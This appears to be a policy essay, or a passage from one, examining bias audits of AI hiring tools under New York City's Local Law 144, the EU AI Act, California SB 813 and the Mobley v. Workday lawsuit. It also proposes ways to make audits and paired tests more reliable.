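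Small groups make the ratio unstable. If a tool selects three of ten applicants from a small ethnic group and 40% of the largest group, the ratio is again 0.75. One more selection from the small group would raise it to 1, and one fewer would lower it to 0.5. Even if all ten had the same 40% chance as applicants in the largest group, the tool would select three or fewer of them about 38% of the time.

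New York therefore lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. But the reliability of a group's ratio depends on the number of people in the group, not their share of the data. An audit of 100,000 applicants could leave out a group of 1,900, which is easily enough people for a reliable ratio.

### What employers published

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the search and a follow-up survey of the employers found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and few real applicants would search that long.

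For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 116 audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. The later study covers more audits, but much of the difference may arise because the first figure counts individual ratios and the second counts audits with at least one low ratio. If 3% of ratios are low and an audit reports 20 ratios, the chance that at least one is low is about 46% (1 − 0.97²⁰).

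Neither figure is a good guide to how the tools treat applicants, because the data behind the audits are poor. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *x* applicants are of unknown sex, the true selection rate for women lies between two extremes:

selected / (applied + *x*) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*)

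Suppose the tool selected 150 of 500 known women, and another 200 applicants did not state their sex. The women's selection rate would be 21% (150/700) if all 200 were women the tool rejected, and 50% (350/700) if all 200 were women it selected. If the men's rate is 40%, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be anywhere from 0.54 to 1.25. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios the researchers could check might really be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, 28% might be below 0.8.

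About 16% of the audit reports relied on test data rather than data from real applicants. At least one auditor had produced the scores with a random number generator, and no one can learn anything about the tool from such an audit.

When audits pool data from several employers, readers often can't tell how much of it came from the employer named on the report. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies about tools from the vendor HireVue seem to contain the same results. In addition, 62% of the audits did not identify the job, and the pymetrics data showed that a good overall ratio can hide large gaps in particular jobs.

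Auditors have noticed these weaknesses too. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the audit company Eticas, found problems with the law's data requirements, choice of groups and metrics while building software to automate these audits. They describe the problems in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025).

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

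The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So two employers can use the same software, and only one of them may need an audit. An employer that weights the software's score and a recruiter's rating equally can argue that the score doesn't outweigh any other factor.

In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people who had the final say copied a moderately biased AI almost exactly. An employer can therefore stay outside the law by honestly reporting that its recruiters make the decisions, even if they follow the software and pass on its bias.

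Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and nobody routinely checks their decisions. Of the 26 employers that answered a survey by Wright and colleagues, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit along with a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is hiding a bad result. The researchers could therefore count employers that complied but not those that broke the law.

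An employer with a bad result has good reason to hide it. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a lawsuit for much more. In interviews for *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study cited by Wright and colleagues, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below four-fifths. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it.

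Published audits can make covered tools look fairer than they are if employers with bad results are less likely to post them. Suppose 100 employers use covered tools and half of the tools have a low ratio. If 20 employers with good results post their audits and only two with bad results do, 91% of the published audits will show good results.

The city could fix much of this by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement each year that it uses no automated tool to assess candidates. Inspectors could then check a random sample of the statements. The definition of an automated tool should cover any score or ranking that a recruiter sees before deciding, since its effect on her does not depend on how much weight the employer officially gives it.

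A broader rule would have a drawback. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even without enforcement. Avoiding the tools protects applicants only if the recruiters who replace the software are less biased.

### Enforcement in New York

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises it. Of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's complaint line, 75% never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The Comptroller's staff also found at least 17 potential violations among 32 companies whose published audits the department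 had examined, finding only one problem.

The low number of complaints under the law is therefore weak evidence of how well employers behave. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that staff at the complaint line told one test caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, annual monitoring of audits and more help from the city's technology office. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, but their employer, DCI, sells these audits and benefits if companies expect it too. If the department mainly improves its reviews of published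 audits, employers that publish nothing will still be the least likely to be penalized.

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study and a public report on how these tools affect employees.

### What is harder with LLMs

New York City passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. The law covers tools that produce "simplified output", such as a score, a tag or a ranking. If an LLM writes a paragraph about each candidate, an employer can argue that the law doesn't apply, even if the recruiter reads only that paragraph.

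An audit of an LLM is valid only for the model, prompt and settings that the auditor tested. Karvonen and Marks found that adding ordinary details about the employer to the prompt can introduce bias. A new version of the model can remove or reverse that bias, so a yearly audit could be out of date within weeks. It would be better to repeat the audit whenever the model version changes, the prompt includes new information or the model is used for a new type of job. Repeating it after every change of wording would be excessive, since rewording alone made little difference in several studies.

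If a vendor sells an LLM screener to 300 employers, each with its own prompt, and changes the model twice during the year, there are 900 combinations of prompt and model to test. The LLM's developer can't do this alone, because it doesn't know what prompts the employers will write. A single pooled ratio for all 300 would reveal little about any of them. And if a recruiter pastes CVs into a general chatbot and asks for a shortlist, there may be no scores to audit afterwards.

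Employers also lack data on which groups applicants belong to. Only about 40% of pymetrics' applicants stated their race. An employer could guess race from names, but errors would affect the ratio, and applicants may object to the guessing.

### Impact ratios or paired tests

US law distinguishes between treating people differently because of their race or sex and using a neutral practice that disadvantages one group more than another. A paired test can provide evidence of the first, and an impact ratio can provide evidence of the second. A low ratio does not settle the legal question, because the employer can still show that the practice is job-related and necessary. The applicants can then argue that a less unequal practice would have worked as well.

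| | Impact ratio | Paired test |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor needs | Applicants' results and their groups | Access to the tool with the employer's prompt |
| When it can start | After enough people have applied | Before the first person applies |
| What it detects | A gap in outcomes, whatever the cause | A difference that a name or other sign causes |
| What it can miss | Bias that offsets a real difference in qualifications | A rule, such as one on career breaks, that affects one group more |
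| How a company could exploit it | By choosing a favourable cut-off or pooling the data | By tuning the model to do well on obvious tests |

Paired tests suit LLMs well because they need no data on real applicants' race, and an auditor can repeat them as soon as the model changes. The tests need to be large, but software can process them quickly. If 6% of pairs get different answers, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an auditor needs about 9,200 pairs to measure the gap in acceptance rates to within half a percentage point. The CVs should also look like ordinary applications, since current models easily recognise four identical ones as a test of bias.

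But a paired test can't replace the impact ratio, because it misses gaps that don't depend on names. A good rule would therefore require paired tests before use and after every important change and, once enough people had applied, impact ratios for each type of job at the employer's real cut-off.

Both measures depend on access, which New York's rules leave largely to the auditor to arrange. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, observe that the rules also leave open what evidence the auditor should collect and how to interpret it. Different people need different things:

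- The auditor needs to run the tool with the employer's own prompt and cut-off, and to see each applicant's result.
- The employer needs its vendor's cooperation, because most employers lease their software and can't examine the model.
- The regulator needs the full report, not just the summary, and the power to demand records from employers that claim to be exempt.
- Researchers need a public archive. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching, and found that some companies had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address.
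- Applicants need the results for the job they applied for and the version of the software that assessed them.

### The EU's high-risk duties

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to do most of the work before they sell a system. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also examine the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. As passed in 2024, the Act lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This would help with the missing data that weaken New York's audits.

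Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it, disregard its output and stop it. The overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The hiring experiment suggests that awareness alone may not be enough. The Act would do more for applicants if it also required employers to record how often their overseers disagree with the software.

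The duties are stricter than New York's because they require developers to reduce bias, not just report it. But the Act sets no numerical limit on bias, and developers of hiring tools can generally assess their own compliance without an outside auditor. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the high-risk duties as mostly self-regulation and notes that companies do not always have to disclose audit reports.

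This scheme doesn't suit LLMs well. A company that builds a CV screener on someone else's model can't examine its pretraining text, so it has to rely on testing the finished product. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a screening tool may also take on the developer's duties, probably without realising it.

National Law Review reports that none of this applies to hiring tools until 2 December 2027, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the start. The regulation explains that the technical standards were late and that national authorities had not set up their systems for checking compliance. That is a fair reason for some delay, since a developer can hardly prove that its data are "sufficiently representative" if nobody has worked out how to measure representativeness.

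The delay will last longer for some products. According to the software company Modulos, high-risk systems already on the market before the new date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. If regulators don't treat a new version of the underlying LLM as a significant change, a vendor could sell a screener in November 2027 and keep updating its model for years without having to comply.

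### California's voluntary verification

California's Senate Bill 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. It does not require anyone to get an audit. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), never mentions bias or discrimination. A verification organisation could presumably still audit a hiring tool, because the law's definition of an audit includes checks on compliance with other state laws.

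The law's provisions on independence would be worth copying in a bias audit rule. An auditor may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must consider whether an auditor has conflicts of interest and develop a suspension procedure for auditors that includes a review of misleading reports.

An earlier version of the law, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have protected companies from civil liability for harm caused by AI that a private organisation had certified. A company whose AI was certified would then have had little reason to look for problems the certifier had missed. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

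### Suing afterwards: *Mobley v. Workday*

A government can let people sue for discrimination afterwards instead of requiring audits in advance. Illinois strengthened this approach in January 2026, when its Human Rights Act began to prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and to require notice (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

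The most important test of liability is *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California. Derek Mobley sued the software company in 2023, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants could join, and more than 15,000 have.

The case could make vendors responsible as well as employers. In June 2026 the court let claims under California law proceed, even for people who lived and applied elsewhere, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday ran the screening from California. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that under California law, a company that screens applicants for an employer can be directly liable for discrimination. But New York City's law places duties only on employers and employment agencies, although vendors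 build and control most of the tools.

The same ruling allowed a claim that software can infer illness from signs such as gaps in employment. New York's audits would not test for this, because they cover only race and sex.

Workday has fought the case at every stage. HR Dive reports that the company argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, a view two appeals courts share. On 10 November it asked the court not to let applicants sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability, and to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday describing itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday also says that two different companies built the disputed features and that each customer configures them. Mills reports that the hearing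 is due on 9 March 2027. The court has not yet ruled on whether the software discriminated.

Lawsuits have some advantages over audits. Lawmakers don't have to choose a measure in advance, a court can order the company to hand over its records, and applicants who win may receive compensation. But lawsuits are slow. The hearing on whether applicants can sue as a group will come about four years after Mobley filed his claim, and the software has probably changed several times since he filed it. If the court breaks up the collective, few of the 15,000 are likely to pay for their own case.

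Suing is also difficult for people who don't know how an employer assessed them. To belong to the age collective, applicants must show that Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and the company says there is no evidence that it did. A law requiring employers to keep records of how they assessed applicants, and to notify them, would make it much easier to settle whether the AI had assessed someone.

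Private lawsuits matter more now that federal agencies have stepped back. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, supported Mobley earlier in the case. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement.

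The fear of being sued can also discourage employers from publishing bad audit results. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered protection to employers that publish audits under a local law. Limited protection might help. An employer that found a gap, reported it and corrected it within 90 days could be spared extra penalties, but applicants it had already harmed should still be able to claim compensation.

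### Do audits create false confidence?

Critics worry that a weak audit is worse than none, because it makes biased software look safe. New York provides some evidence for this. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Another audit, based only on test data, marked every result green. News outlets had reported that companies must prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", although the law lets them use it whatever the audit finds.

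A "passed" label could make the bias more harmful if recruiters relied more on the software because of it. This is plausible but needs testing. Researchers could show recruiters the same biased recommendations with and without an audit certificate and compare their choices.

Supporters of audits can reply that without them, people would usually have no information about bias in these systems. New York's audits are poor, but because they are published, people can find the missing data and the random numbers in them. Without a duty to publish, researchers depend on the few companies that choose to share their records. This is a good reply if someone checks the auditors and if companies can't use a narrow test to claim that their systems are fair in general.

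Strong evidence that checking auditors works comes from another field, pollution control. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed how factories in the Indian state of Gujarat got their pollution audits. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

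A regulator could adapt this for hiring software. It could assign auditors itself and occasionally give them a tool with a planted bias to see whether they find it. To measure compliance, it could inspect a random sample of employers, including those that claim to be exempt. If 120 of 200 employers used covered tools and only 30 of those had published an audit, the compliance rate would be 25%, which Wright and colleagues could not calculate. After a few years, the regulator could check whether the gaps between groups had shrunk more than at similar employers outside the city.

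The regulator could also ban the word "passed" and require a plain statement of what the auditor tested. A statement for an invented product might read: "In March 2027 we tested FitRank 3.2 with this employer's prompt. For purchasing jobs, the women's impact ratio was 0.86, and the sex of 18% of applicants was unknown. Changing only the applicant's name shifted the acceptance rate by less than half a percentage point. We did not test for bias by age or disability."
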